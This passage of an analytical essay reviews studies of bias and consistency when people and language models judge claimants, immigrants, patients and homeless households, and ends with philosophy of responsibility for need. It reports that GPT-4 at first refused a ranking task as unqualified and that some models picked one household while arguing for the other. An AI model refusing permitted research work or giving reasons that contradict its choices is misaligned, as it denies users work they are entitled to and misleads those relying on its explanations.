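| A plumber and a school kitchen assistant | Flat | 57.5% |
| Both long-term unemployed | Council estate | 71.6% |

The claimant's ethnicity made almost no difference, with 63.4 percent willing to sanction a Black British claimant and 62.2 percent a white one. Age mattered about as much as class, with 69.5 percent willing to sanction a 19-year-old and 56.3 percent a 55-year-old.

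A simpler explanation for the class result than closeness is that people penalised one stigmatised group. Respondents treated the architects' child and the plumber's child alike, which closeness does not explain well unless preferences cancelled out in a sample drawn from every class.

The respondents' explanations suggest that the penalty arose because the claimant's background changed how they interpreted the same missed meeting, and so how much control they thought the claimant had. When the claimant came from a council estate, respondents more often wrote that he or she couldn't be bothered to turn up. For the other claimants, they more often accepted the excuse or suggested that the person might be depressed. But the vignette had already given respondents a reason for suspicion, and class might matter less in a file without one.

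Evidence on race is mixed, and the results may depend on what people are asked. De Vries and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Buss in which people favoured less generous benefits for non-white claimants but were no more willing to sanction them.

### Choosing between immigrants

Researchers have used the same experiment to test how nationality affects the choices of people and language models. In the original, Hainmueller and Hopkins (2015) asked Americans to act as immigration officials and choose between two applicants whose country, occupation, education and six other details varied at random. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) gave 10,000 such pairs to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and fitted the same statistical model to the human and machine choices.

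In that model, each detail has a coefficient β, measured against a reference level such as India for country or janitor for occupation. If two applicants differ only in that detail, the chance of choosing the one who has it is

e^β / (1 + e^β)

For an Iraqi rather than an Indian applicant, the human coefficient was −0.63, which works out at 35 percent. The published coefficients imply these chances of choosing the first applicant over the second:

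| Otherwise identical applicants | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi over Indian | 35% | 48% | 59% |
| Sudanese over Indian | 42% | 48% | 58% |
| German over Indian | 55% | 61% | 57% |
| Man over woman | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Doctor over janitor | 68% | 88% | 94% |

The Americans disfavoured Iraqi and Sudanese applicants, while GPT-4 slightly favoured them. GPT-3.5 did not clearly distinguish between Iraqi, Sudanese and Indian applicants, but it favoured Germans. Both models favoured women more than people did.

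The models' statements about nationality were less even-handed than their choices. When Mao and Zhao interviewed them, the models rated Germany and France favourably for their economies and education, and suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks. Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite mismatch with dialect, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

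Mao and Zhao interpret GPT-4's strong preference for the doctor as favouring privileged groups, but much of the doctor's advantage could come from the consistency of GPT-4's answers. These coefficients, like Cohen's *d*, are larger when the answers vary less, and one model is more consistent than a crowd of people. GPT-4's coefficient was 3.6 times the human one for being a doctor and 4.2 times for having more than five years of work experience. A doctor would also be expected to contribute more than a janitor, so occupation tests reciprocity as well as class. The effects of nationality stayed small despite the models' consistency, which strengthens the case that the models gave it little weight.

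GPT-4 almost always rejected applicants who had once entered the United States without authorisation, while people were about 29 percent less likely to choose them. An immigration official has a legal reason to consider that history, so the result is not evidence that the model would reject someone asking for help with rent for the same reason. Both models tested are also old by now, dating from November 2023 and April 2024.

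### Extra care that may not be a favour

The largest audits of identity come from emergency medicine, where it is hard to tell which patients the models treated better. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* that gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further testing for low-income ones. Some also recommended more care, particularly mental-health assessments, for certain groups when there was no medical reason to do so.

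*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, covered 500 cases and 23 backgrounds. On a scale from 0 to 1, models rated the urgency of Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients only 0.015 to 0.018 higher than that of patients with no stated background. For mental-health assessments, the increases reached 0.32 among homeless, gay, bisexual and transgender patients.

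One case was a 45-year-old with lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental-health assessment when the file described the patient as gay, bisexual or transgender, but not when it gave no such information. Two physicians saw no clinical reason for the assessment. It would at least waste the patient's time, and it might lead a doctor to attribute the pain to the patient's state of mind and stop looking for the injury. A needless hospital admission also carries risks, and in the United States the patient may have to pay for it.

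The rent charity could face the same ambiguity. If a model recommended budgeting advice for every tenant who had once been homeless, the charity might count this as extra support, while a tenant who had to attend three sessions before receiving any money would see it as another condition.

Homelessness can also be a sound reason for more care, since someone with pneumonia recovers poorly when sleeping outside. The audit compares each version with a file that omits the patient's background, so it shows that the homeless label changed the answer but not which answer was right. GPT-4o's explanations did not establish which was right either. The researchers questioned the model about 40 cases in which it had recommended a mental-health assessment only when the file stated the patient's background. It withdrew the recommendation in 24, though models often back down when questioned.

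Comparing labelled files with unlabelled ones has another problem. Emergency notes seldom mention a patient's sexuality, so a model may treat any mention of it as relevant to the complaint. In four of the five example cases that Omar and colleagues publish, most models also switched to recommending an assessment when the file called the patient heterosexual. Comparing gay patients with heterosexual ones is fairer, and the researchers report a large gap there too. Models recommended assessments about 32 percent more often for LGBTQIA+ patients.

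*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for poverty when it tested ten models on 100 gastroenterology cases. Compared with an unlabelled patient, the models' odds of recommending a mental-health referral were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients, 1.48 times for unemployed patients and 1.63 times for Black homeless patients. The odds were also significantly higher for homeless patients of every other race, so homelessness seems to have an effect regardless of race.

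#### Who gets seen first

A place in the queue resembles a grant more than a referral does, because nearly everyone waiting wants to be seen sooner, and moving one person up moves someone else down. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) made 12 copies of each real emergency patient's record, one for each combination of six racial groups and two sexes. Seven models then assigned each copy an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

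For the same symptoms, GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average of 2.38 and white men 3.05, a difference of two-thirds of a level. This difference is far larger than the effects of race in the Mount Sinai study, and it is the reverse of the usual disparities in American health care. Race had a statistically significant effect in five of the seven models. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no detectable effect of race or sex.

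The models differ more in which group they rank last than Lee and colleagues suggest. They write that white men were the least preferred group in all the models, but in their table white men come last in only three of the seven, once in a tie with Asian men. GPT-4o gave the lowest priority to American Indian patients of both sexes, and Gemini to Black men, although Gemini's differences could be due to chance.

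Prompting the models to reason before answering generally reduced the gaps, as reasoning did in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test. In GPT-4o mini, the gap between white men and Native Hawaiian women fell from 0.66 of a level to 0.23.

Most of these models are now at least two years old. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports a newer test, from January 2026, of OpenAI's consumer health service. The service underestimated the urgency of serious cases in 17.0 percent of answers to Black patients and 14.3 percent of answers to patients of unstated race. The difference was not significant, but the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.51 to 7.53. The data are therefore compatible with Black patients facing anywhere from about half to more than seven times the odds of such an error, so the test is not evidence of equal treatment.

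The same test did detect a large effect from a factor other than identity, the opinion of friends or family. In borderline cases, a remark that they thought the symptoms were minor raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3 to 13.3 percent.

### Nationality as a guess about need

Models may also respond to identity because it suggests how badly off someone is. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) tested this in *Need or Reputation?* by having five models play a professor who could share a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV with only one of two people requesting it. One came from the Global North, broadly the world's richer countries, and the other from the Global South. They paired 32 northern countries with 80 southern ones and presented every pair in both orders.

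In a pilot, the models approved every request, whatever the country, when they received requests one at a time. They showed a preference only when they had to refuse someone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o usually chose the southern requester, while two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3n E2B, usually chose the northern one.

Choosing the southern requester could mean that a model favours the Global South as a group, or that it assumes people there have less. AlDahoul and colleagues separated the two by using national income. In outline, they estimated:

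log-odds of choosing the southern requester = a + b × log(southern income / northern income) + effect of the order

Income here means GDP per person. If both countries are equally rich, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the income term drops out. The constant *a* then gives the preference that remains. If *a* converts to a probability of 50 percent, that would mean no preference for either region.

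| Model | Chose the southern requester overall | Estimate at equal national income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 60% (50 to 70) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 48% (36 to 59) |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 35% (23 to 49) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 15% | 11–13% |

For the three large models, most or all of the preference for the South disappears at equal income, and GPT-4o's reverses. In the raw choices, these models almost always selected requesters from Rwanda and Ethiopia but rarely those from Qatar or Kuwait. When the southern country was richer, they chose its requester in only 38 to 44 percent of cases. Such pairs made up 6.3 percent of the total, so the estimates at equal income rest on few direct comparisons.

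The small models' choices looked more like in-group favouritism. Income had little or no effect, and the models preferred the North even when the two countries were equally rich. Gemma chose Georgian requesters far more often than most other southern ones. In 40 percent of its explanations for these choices, it mentioned that the requesters were near the university, apparently confusing the country with the American state. Gemma and Llama also tended to pick whoever came first in the prompt, but AlDahoul and colleagues found that the northern preference remained after they allowed for this. Small models might appeal to a charity with little money and confidential files because they can run on a laptop without a cloud service.

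Even the large models' rule is only partly about need. The models were given the requester's country and academic rank, but no information about the person's finances. A professor at a well-funded institute in Kigali may have better library access than a part-time lecturer in Ohio, yet the rule would favour the professor. If the rent charity's model inferred from Daniel's Nigerian surname that he was poor, it would be using his identity as evidence of need even though his bank balance was in the file. The study did not test whether models stop making such inferences when they are given information about the individual.

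Its prompts also told the models to analyse both people and avoid arbitrary decisions, which may have encouraged them to look for signs of disadvantage. Helping someone with a CV also differs from giving them rent money. The large models' preference for the South was weakest for CVs and strongest for paywalled articles, where a lack of funds is most clearly an obstacle.

### Protected traits and other marks

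A tendency to favour minorities appeared as early as 2023. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic asked the company's Claude 2 for yes-or-no decisions in 70 kinds of situation, including benefits. When the other facts were the same, the model was more likely to decide in favour of women and non-white people, and less likely to decide in favour of older people. Telling it that discrimination was illegal greatly reduced the differences. The model is long out of date, but the study showed that an audit should look for discrimination in both directions.

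Later audits suggest that models rarely penalise claimants for a stated race or nationality in the way prejudiced people do. GPT-4 did not show the public's reluctance to admit Iraqis, several triage models gave minority patients higher priority, and Lukk found a small advantage for Black claimants in single ratings of aid requests. Gemma and Llama are the clearest exceptions.

Safety training is a plausible reason for the difference between the large and small models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to choose between the two researchers in 3.3 percent of its answers, typically on the grounds that deciding by nationality alone would be discrimination. It decided by nationality in nearly all the rest. But no study here compared a model before and after such training, and the large models differ from the small ones in many other ways.

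Nobody has as strong a reason to train models to disregard a stay in a hostel or a drink-driving conviction as to disregard a protected trait. Homelessness, low income and unemployment all changed medical recommendations, and the stigmatised causes in Lukk's aid requests changed the amounts far more than names did. But sexual orientation and gender reassignment, which are protected in Britain, produced some of the largest effects in the medical audits. Models may have learned to avoid treating such patients worse without learning when to ignore the trait.

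There is especially little evidence on how addiction and criminal records affect models' judgments. Dickerson and colleagues found that models often favoured the kidney patient with fewer serious crimes, and the drunk driver in Lukk's study had caused his own need. Neither study shows how a model would treat a tenant who lost his job in a layoff and has a ten-year-old conviction. That case would test whether models count a criminal record against a claimant even when he isn't to blame for his need.

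Class is nearly as neglected. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found biases by income and insurance status more often than by education, but these are only some of the things people recognise as class. An accent, a school or an address may matter more. None of these audits tested a model on anything like the council-estate vignette, where the penalty came from how people interpreted a doubtful excuse. An audit that changed only the address in an otherwise spotless file could easily miss such a penalty.

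## Need: do models find the people who need help most?

If a model always ranked the neediest applicant first, an address or a surname could do little harm, because it would only break ties. Most audits hold need constant to measure the effect of other cues, so they don't show whether models recognise need. The most direct evidence comes from homelessness services, where staff rank households for a small number of places in supported housing.

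### Need, vulnerability, urgency and capacity to benefit

Suppose two households want the one available place in a city's transitional housing, which offers a home and support for an extended period. Helen is 61, has heart failure and has been homeless three times. She is in her sister's spare room and can stay until the end of next month. The Carters, a healthy couple with a six-year-old, are sleeping in their car.

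On a winter night the Carters are in greater need, because they would be worse off without help. Vulnerability is how likely a household is to come to lasting harm, and here Helen's illness and history put her first. Urgency is how soon help has to arrive, which favours the Carters. Capacity to benefit is each household's expected benefit from the place. Suppose these are the chances that each household will have a home in two years:

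| | Without the place | With the place | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| The Carters | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

The Carters would do better than Helen in the place, but Helen would gain more from it. If her illness limited her chance of doing well there to 35 percent, the Carters would gain more.

American homelessness services generally measure need by vulnerability. Helen is needier by that measure, although she has a bed tonight and the Carters' child does not.

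### Local justice

No general principle determines which household should get the place, and different institutions would choose differently. Jon Elster calls the rules they use "local justice", and his book *Local Justice* (1992) compares how colleges choose students, hospitals transplant patients and armies conscripts. In a review of the book, also titled *Local Justice*, the economist Alvin Roth (1993) explains that such institutions develop their own procedures to balance efficiency and equity. Some, like the rent charity, rank people and help them in order until the resource runs out, while others, like SNAP, help everyone who passes a threshold.

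Das (2021), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, reduces three common rules to a single measure of welfare, *w*:

- Greatest need: choose the person with the lowest *w* before the allocation. Most American homelessness services work this way.
- Best final state: choose the person with the highest *w* afterwards. Some selective state schools admit the pupils who will finish strongest, even if the school adds little.
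- Greatest gain: choose the person for whom *w* rises most. When ventilators run short, doctors pass over patients who would recover anyway and patients who are beyond saving.

If *w* is the chance of having a home in two years, greatest need and greatest gain both favour Helen, while best final state favours the Carters. A model that chose the Carters would break the usual rule for homelessness services, but it might be following a school's rule correctly. Das also warns that decisions that seem fair in each field can together leave one group badly off. For example, Helen could lose out on housing, work and medical treatment, each under a defensible rule.

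### How people choose between households

In *Just Resource Allocation?*, Kube, Das and colleagues (2022) showed 458 people ten pairs of homeless households based on records from St. Louis, Missouri. Participants chose which household in each pair should get transitional housing, knowing that the other would go to an emergency shelter. They saw facts such as income, household size and disability. Some also saw a statistical forecast that each household had a low, medium or high chance of needing homelessness services again within two years.

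In each pair, a vulnerability-oriented choice gave the place to the household at greater risk, while an outcome-oriented choice followed the rule of best final state and gave it to the household likely to do better. The researchers did not test the rule of greatest gain, which is hard to isolate with only three levels of risk.

In a later task, participants saw only forecasts. Of the 179 people who were not told which rule to follow, 94 consistently favoured the better outcome, 67 consistently favoured the more vulnerable household, and 18 did neither. People seemed to have principles but could not apply them without forecasts of the risks. When they had seen only the facts about each household, the outcome-oriented and vulnerability-oriented groups had chosen almost the same way, with each making about four outcome-oriented choices in ten. With forecasts added, the outcome-oriented group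 made 6.8 such choices in ten and the other group made 2.7.

The forecasts also seem to have changed some people's principles. About two-thirds of those who had seen forecasts before the final task were outcome-oriented, compared with about a third of those who had not.

The choice of rule affects many real households. When the researchers drew random pairs from the St. Louis records and used exact probabilities, the two rules led to different choices in about a third of pairs. With five households competing for one place, the choices differed 63 percent of the time.

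### Models given the same pairs

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, about each of the same ten pairs ten times. GPT-4 at first refused, on the grounds that it was not qualified, so the researchers repeated the request until it chose.

When the models saw only the facts about each household, they resembled the human participants. A model usually repeated its choice when it saw the same pair again, but it favoured the vulnerable household in some pairs and the better outcome in others. When the models saw only the forecasts, each almost always followed one rule. Seven of the eight favoured the better outcome, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in only 6 percent of its answers.

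When given both facts and forecasts, most models moved towards the rule they had followed with forecasts alone. Asking them to make their own forecast first had little effect, although exposure to forecasts had apparently changed the orientation of about a third of people.

The prompt did not specify which rule to follow, so none of these choices was a mistake. But under federal policy, communities are supposed to put the most vulnerable first. An agency that gave a model risk scores without stating this rule could easily get the opposite priority.

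### Ranking real households

Pokharel and colleagues then used the full questionnaires of 1,584 households (325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people) that had sought help in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. To keep the files confidential, they ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, on their own computers. The models have 8 billion and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable values that store what a model has learned.

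Models rank long lists unreliably, so the researchers asked about two households at a time. They sampled about 40 percent of the possible pairs, which came to some 21,000 comparisons for the single adults alone. A method called Rank Centrality then turned the answers into a ranking. It imagines a token that keeps moving from each household to others that the model preferred. The token spends more time at households that win often, especially against other frequent winners. In symbols, a household's score π satisfies

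π(j) = sum over all i of π(i) × P(i, j)

where P(i, j) is the chance that the token moves from household i to household j. The household with the highest score comes first.

Contradictory answers make it harder to rank households. Suppose a model puts Helen above the Carters, the Carters above a man called Luis, and Luis above Helen. If these were the only comparisons, the token would spend a third of its time at each and all three would tie. In a longer list, their order would depend on comparisons with other households.

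#### Two runs of the same model

The researchers ran the whole procedure twice for each model and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Households | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Suppose the city had places for 32 of the 325 single adults. With a correlation of 0.25 between the rankings from two runs, roughly six of the 32 people chosen in one run would also be chosen in the other, if the rankings agreed about equally well at the top and further down. Chance alone would give about three.

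The researchers also estimated which answers had most influence on each ranking. Where a household was sleeping often mattered, but living in a car raised a family's priority in one of Llama's two rankings of families and lowered it in the other. Unanswered questions also affected the order, so people might move up or down the list for declining to say whether they had ever used a crisis service. Some of these answers were probably rare, which would make the estimates of their influence unstable.

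#### Agreement with the official scores

St. Louis has used two scoring systems, the Risk/Medical Frailty Score and the better-known VI-SPDAT, a scored questionnaire about housing history, health and risks. Correlations between the models' rankings and the VI-SPDAT ranged from −0.20 to 0.22, and those with the frailty score ranged from −0.03 to 0.16. All six of Llama's correlations with the VI-SPDAT were negative, so it tended to rank households officially rated as more vulnerable slightly lower.

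Instability explains some, but not all, of this weak agreement. As a rule of thumb, a measure's correlation with an accurate standard can be no higher than the square root of the correlation between its repeated results. For DeepSeek's rankings of single adults, that limit is about 0.7, but their correlations with the VI-SPDAT were 0.12 and 0.07.

The wording of the prompt may explain more. The researchers interpreted each choice as a judgment of vulnerability, but they had prompted the models to choose which household to prioritise for transitional housing. If Llama tended to choose households that were likely to do well there, as most models did when given only forecasts, we would expect negative correlations. The experiment cannot distinguish a model that fails to detect vulnerability from one that detects it but chooses by another rule.

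#### Agreement with caseworkers

The researchers also checked whether the rankings predicted who had received intensive housing help. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen recipient ranked above a randomly chosen non-recipient, so 0.5 is chance. Among single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored 0.69, Llama 0.62 and DeepSeek about 0.52. For families and young people, every ranking, official or not, scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Only 68 single adults had received this help, and the confidence intervals for the VI-SPDAT and Llama overlap, so the official score's lead over Llama is uncertain.

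Caseworkers' decisions can be systematic even when these figures are low. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2024) studied decisions made in St. Louis from 2007 to 2014, before the city adopted a formula. A statistical model trained on 34 facts about each household scored 0.94 at predicting who got transitional housing. Caseworkers departed from simple rules mostly for less vulnerable households, and the households they moved up to transitional housing were expected to gain more than average, which suggests they weighed benefit as well as risk.

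Their decisions were predictable, but that does not prove they were fair. One of the simple rules that best matched them gave transitional housing to low-income households headed by young men, and a rule that depends on sex needs a good justification.

### Why the official scores are a weak standard

The models' disagreement with the VI-SPDAT does not show that they overlooked need. Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* that white clients in Los Angeles tended to score higher than others, that the score does not capture vulnerability accurately, and that its creators never intended it for matching people to housing. Los Angeles now uses it to decide who is eligible for housing, not the order in which they receive it.

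Hennepin County's *Dropping racially biased tool create more equitable access to services* gives similar reasons for abandoning the tool, and the National Alliance to End Homelessness's *Next Generation Assessment Tools Series* describes it as being phased out. A model that reproduced the scores perfectly would also reproduce their racial bias.

Caseworkers' decisions are an imperfect standard too, because they depend on which homes are free. Some supportive housing is open only to veterans or to people with HIV because of its funding terms. Helen could be first in line and a veteran further down could still be housed before her. Many vulnerable people also get no offer at all because there are too few homes. Los Angeles had more than 75,000 homeless people in January 2024 and about 22,000 units of permanent housing, most of them already occupied.

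A better test, which the St. Louis study did not run, would follow households over time and check whether those the model ranked highest fared worst without intensive help.

However, the instability is a problem even without an outside standard to judge the rankings against. If the same model ranks the same families twice and the two rankings are almost unrelated, at least one must be wrong.

### The same model with a better prompt

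Much of that instability came from the set-up. In *Can LLMs Rank?* (June 2026), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues tested a new prompt on the same St. Louis households. In it, they defined vulnerability, told the model to avoid moral judgments and stereotypes, allowed ties and asked for a short reason. They also set the temperature to 0.1, which limits randomness.

Llama 3 8B's rankings, which had barely agreed with each other before, now scored between 0.88 and 0.92 on Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings. Tau is usually lower than Spearman's correlation for the same data, so the change of measure does not explain the improvement. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the definition and how much from the temperature.

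They also counted contradictions like the one between Helen, the Carters and Luis. If *r* is the share of all possible trios that form such a circle, their coefficient of consistency for a long list is approximately

ζ = 1 − 4r

Choosing by coin flip would produce a circle in a quarter of trios and score about 0. Among families, Llama scored 0.87, or about one circle in 30 trios. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.79, or about one in 19, yet its rankings of families changed least between runs. A model can produce much the same circles in every run, so comparing two runs will not reveal all its inconsistencies.

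The new study did not compare the rankings with official scores, caseworkers' decisions or later outcomes. A ranking can be stable and still put the wrong people first, and the researchers note that their measures cannot detect a consistently biased judge.

Their definition of vulnerability is also debatable. They treat the more vulnerable household as the one more likely to need services again within two years if it receives assistance now. This measures who will do badly even with help, but need depends on what would happen to a household without it. Helen ranks higher on both criteria in the example, but the criteria could give different results for someone who would be desperate without a place and secure with one.

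All the models in both ranking studies had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the household rankings with a current large model. The results are therefore a poor guide to what the strongest models could do. They are more relevant to an agency that, like the researchers, keeps confidential files on its own modest computers. Much larger models with downloadable weights now exist, so researchers could repeat the rankings without sending the files to an outside company.

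### When models are told to be fair

Larger models have favored total benefit when given the numbers. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro how much each person valued each object and asked them to divide the objects fairly. In the standard case, five people shared 15 objects.

The researchers compared each division with two standards. The first is total welfare, the sum of the values that people place on what they receive, which is highest when every object goes to whoever values it most. The second is envy-freeness up to one good, which requires that nobody prefer another person's share, minus one object, to their own. Someone who values her own share at 20 and another person's reduced share at 60 scores 33 percent (20/60), and a division's score is the lowest from any such comparison.

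| | Share of maximum total welfare | Envy-freeness up to one good |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Standard fair-division algorithm | 86% | 100% |

The algorithm, which maximises the product of people's values rather than their sum, fully met the fairness standard but lost 6 to 8 points of total welfare. The models were told to be fair, but on average they left one person with a far worse share than another.

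The researchers generated cases in which the two standards conflict. The models scored better on envy-freeness with real requests from Spliddit, a website for dividing goods. Describing the objects as heirlooms or machines made little difference, but describing the task as a mathematical problem with no mention of fairness helped GPT-4o and Gemini, apparently because they had interpreted "fair" in their own way.

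*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) reports a similar tendency in a longer simulation, where models assigned paid tasks to members of a community over many rounds. Many models favoured efficiency over an even spread of work, and more so when researchers limited the length of the models' answers. Prompts containing threats or temptations could push them towards fairer divisions.

Neither experiment included need itself. A person who values a lamp at 90 may be a collector who already has ten and doesn't need another. But in aid, maximising total benefit predictably favours the people who can benefit most. If Helen's heart failure limited how much housing could help her, a model that maximised total benefit would give the place to the Carters.

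This preference is not universal. The models that Lukk tested split money equally when only the names differed, and some large models favoured researchers from poorer countries. Those cases gave no figures for each person's gain, so the models had no total to maximise.

### Winning or losing by chance

An unstable ranking is in effect an unannounced lottery for claimants. In the study by Hosseini and colleagues, many models openly chose at random between two kidney patients, giving each an equal chance. Chance also affects a household that ranks 20th in one run and 200th in the next, but if it is refused aid, it will be told that others had greater need.

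Random variation between runs can look like a deservingness effect. If a model ranked Mark near the bottom of a list and Paul near the top, Mark would naturally blame his drinking, and a caseworker looking for an explanation would find the drinking in his file. But a second run might have reversed the order. Mark cannot rely on the model's stated reason either. In the 2026 ranking study, models occasionally selected one household and then argued for the other, and the researchers used another model to decide which choice to count.

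Chance can also hide a real effect. Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers are effectively coin flips, and in the rest it always ranks Paul above Mark because of the drinking. Paul then wins 70 percent of the time. In an audit of ten pairs, that means about seven wins, but a model with no preference would give him seven or more about 17 percent of the time, so the tester could not tell the two models apart. With 100 pairs, 70 wins would be very strong evidence of a penalty, because a model with no preference would give Paul 70 or more wins in fewer than one in 10,000 audits.

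Comparing group averages will not reveal the problem either, because random errors affect everyone. An audit could find identical average ranks for Black and white households even if each household's rank depended largely on chance. Pokharel and colleagues consider this a procedural wrong in itself, because people in the same position are entitled to the same treatment, and a more serious one when a single system decides for a whole population. A family that gets an erratic caseworker may find a more consistent one at another agency, but not if both agencies use the same ranking.

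## Should responsibility for one's need count?

People in the same position should get the same treatment, but that principle does not settle whether Paul and Mark are in the same position. If Mark's drinking is a good reason to give him less, models that penalise fault when dividing money are taking account of a relevant fact that models ignore when they choose at random between kidney patients.

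Philosophers have mostly debated this question when discussing taxes, hospitals and public benefits. Their arguments apply to models too, because the reasons for or against blaming a claimant do not depend on who blames them.

### The argument from responsibility

Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, gives an influential version of the case for counting responsibility. In outline, it runs:

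1. Justice requires that nobody be worse off than others through brute luck, meaning bad luck that did not result from a risk the person could have avoided.
2. A disadvantage that people could have avoided reflects their choices, not brute luck.
3. Making others pay for a disadvantage that someone could easily have avoided takes unfair advantage of them.
4. So people who could have avoided being in need cannot demand, as a matter of justice, that others make up the loss.

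Cohen describes a man who buys his food at Fortnum's, an expensive London shop, because he can't be bothered to walk to a street market. He needs more money than other people to live equally well, and so does a patient who needs kidney dialysis. Cohen thinks it would be exploitative to make others pay for the shopper's waste, but not to make them pay for the dialysis.

Ronald Dworkin introduced the distinction between brute luck and chosen risk, but he and Cohen disagreed about where to apply it. According to Cohen, Dworkin held people responsible for their tastes but treated a craving as a handicap if the person wished not to have it. Cohen objects that some people with cravings never reflect enough to form that wish, and that refusing them help for that reason would be unfair. He would ask whether they could have avoided the craving or could overcome it now. People who could not have avoided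 it but could now overcome it may ask for help with the effort, which for a drinker might mean treatment.

Cohen's position is milder than step 4 suggests. He treats choice as a matter of degree and writes that no aspect of anyone's situation is wholly due to genuine choice. Mark would therefore have a weaker claim than Paul, but he would still have one. Cohen is also describing what justice requires "as opposed to charity", so a rent charity could help Mark even if he had no claim.

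#### Is it too harsh?

In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) calls views of this kind luck egalitarianism and argues that they abandon people who make mistakes. She imagines an uninsured driver who causes a crash with an illegal turn. The ambulance crew learns that he was at fault and leaves him to die at the roadside. There are practical reasons not to judge fault at the scene, but Anderson then supposes that the driver is on a respirator and a court has found him at fault. According to Eric Rakowski, the strictest luck egalitarian she discusses, the driver has no claim of justice to further care.

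A luck egalitarian could reply that some outcomes are so terrible that nobody deserves them, however careless they were. Anderson accepts the spirit of this reply but thinks it leads away from luck egalitarianism. A careless driver might suffer far more from the death of her son in the crash than from being refused surgery on her leg. Society still owes her the surgery but owes her no compensation for her son's death. Anderson's concern is that citizens are guaranteed certain goods, including health care, throughout their lives.

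Richard Arneson (1999), one of the philosophers she criticises, offers a different reply that makes responsibility one of three considerations. Helping someone matters more the greater the benefit, the worse off they are, and the less responsible they are for being badly off. Great need or a large benefit can then outweigh fault, so the driver could still get his treatment.

Arneson defends this with a case in which a park rescue team can save only one of three groups: a school party caught in an unexpected blizzard, experienced climbers who knowingly chose a dangerous route, or tourists who ignored warnings and drank on the way. Each rescue would pose the same risk to the rescuers and could save the same number of lives. The park is about to close, so the choice will not affect future visitors' behaviour. Arneson takes it as given that the climbers and the tourists have weaker claims than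 the children.

The comparison has the same flaw as a vignette that changes two details at once, because the children are younger as well as blameless. In a response to her critics, Anderson (1999) says she would also rescue the children, but because adults have a special responsibility to care for them. She adds that it is reasonable to favour people who kept the rules over people who abused them. If there are enough rescuers, however, she thinks it would be unjust to leave the tourists behind, and that they should be saved and fined afterwards.

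The two philosophers are therefore closer than they first appear. Both allow fault to matter in some cases of scarcity, and neither would refuse the tourists available help. Arneson is not fully committed to counting responsibility for its own sake. In *Egalitarianism and Responsibility*, Arneson (1999) argues for either giving priority to the worse off alone or also giving priority to more responsible people.

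#### Is it demeaning to judge?

Even if fault matters in principle, somebody has to judge who was at fault. Anderson gives the example of a man who took up smoking as a soldier and now has lung cancer. To decide whether he deserves treatment, officials would have to judge whether he should have resisted smoking more firmly, given peer pressure, advertising, the stress of combat and his chances to quit after the war. She considers such judgments intrusive and disrespectful.

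The economist John Roemer proposed a more systematic method, which Anderson describes in a footnote. It compares each smoker with people of the same sex, race, class and occupation. If two patients each smoked for the median number of years in their own group, they would have equal claims to help, even if one had smoked for eight years and the other for 25. The method allows for social pressure, but it also means that the state expects less of some classes of citizen than of others.

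Anderson adds that people would have a reason to present themselves as helpless, because they could lose aid by admitting responsibility. The models Lukk tested would create this incentive and a second one, because they also rewarded signs of redemption. An applicant who learned this would either hide the drinking or write a convincing apology for it.

Arneson replies that a principle of justice is not a set of instructions for officials. Institutions lack the information to measure responsibility directly, so they should use whatever rules come closest to the right results at an acceptable cost. This protects his principle from Anderson's objection, but gives little support to a caseworker or a model that penalises fault, since the best practical rule might be to ignore fault.

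#### Having to reveal one's failings

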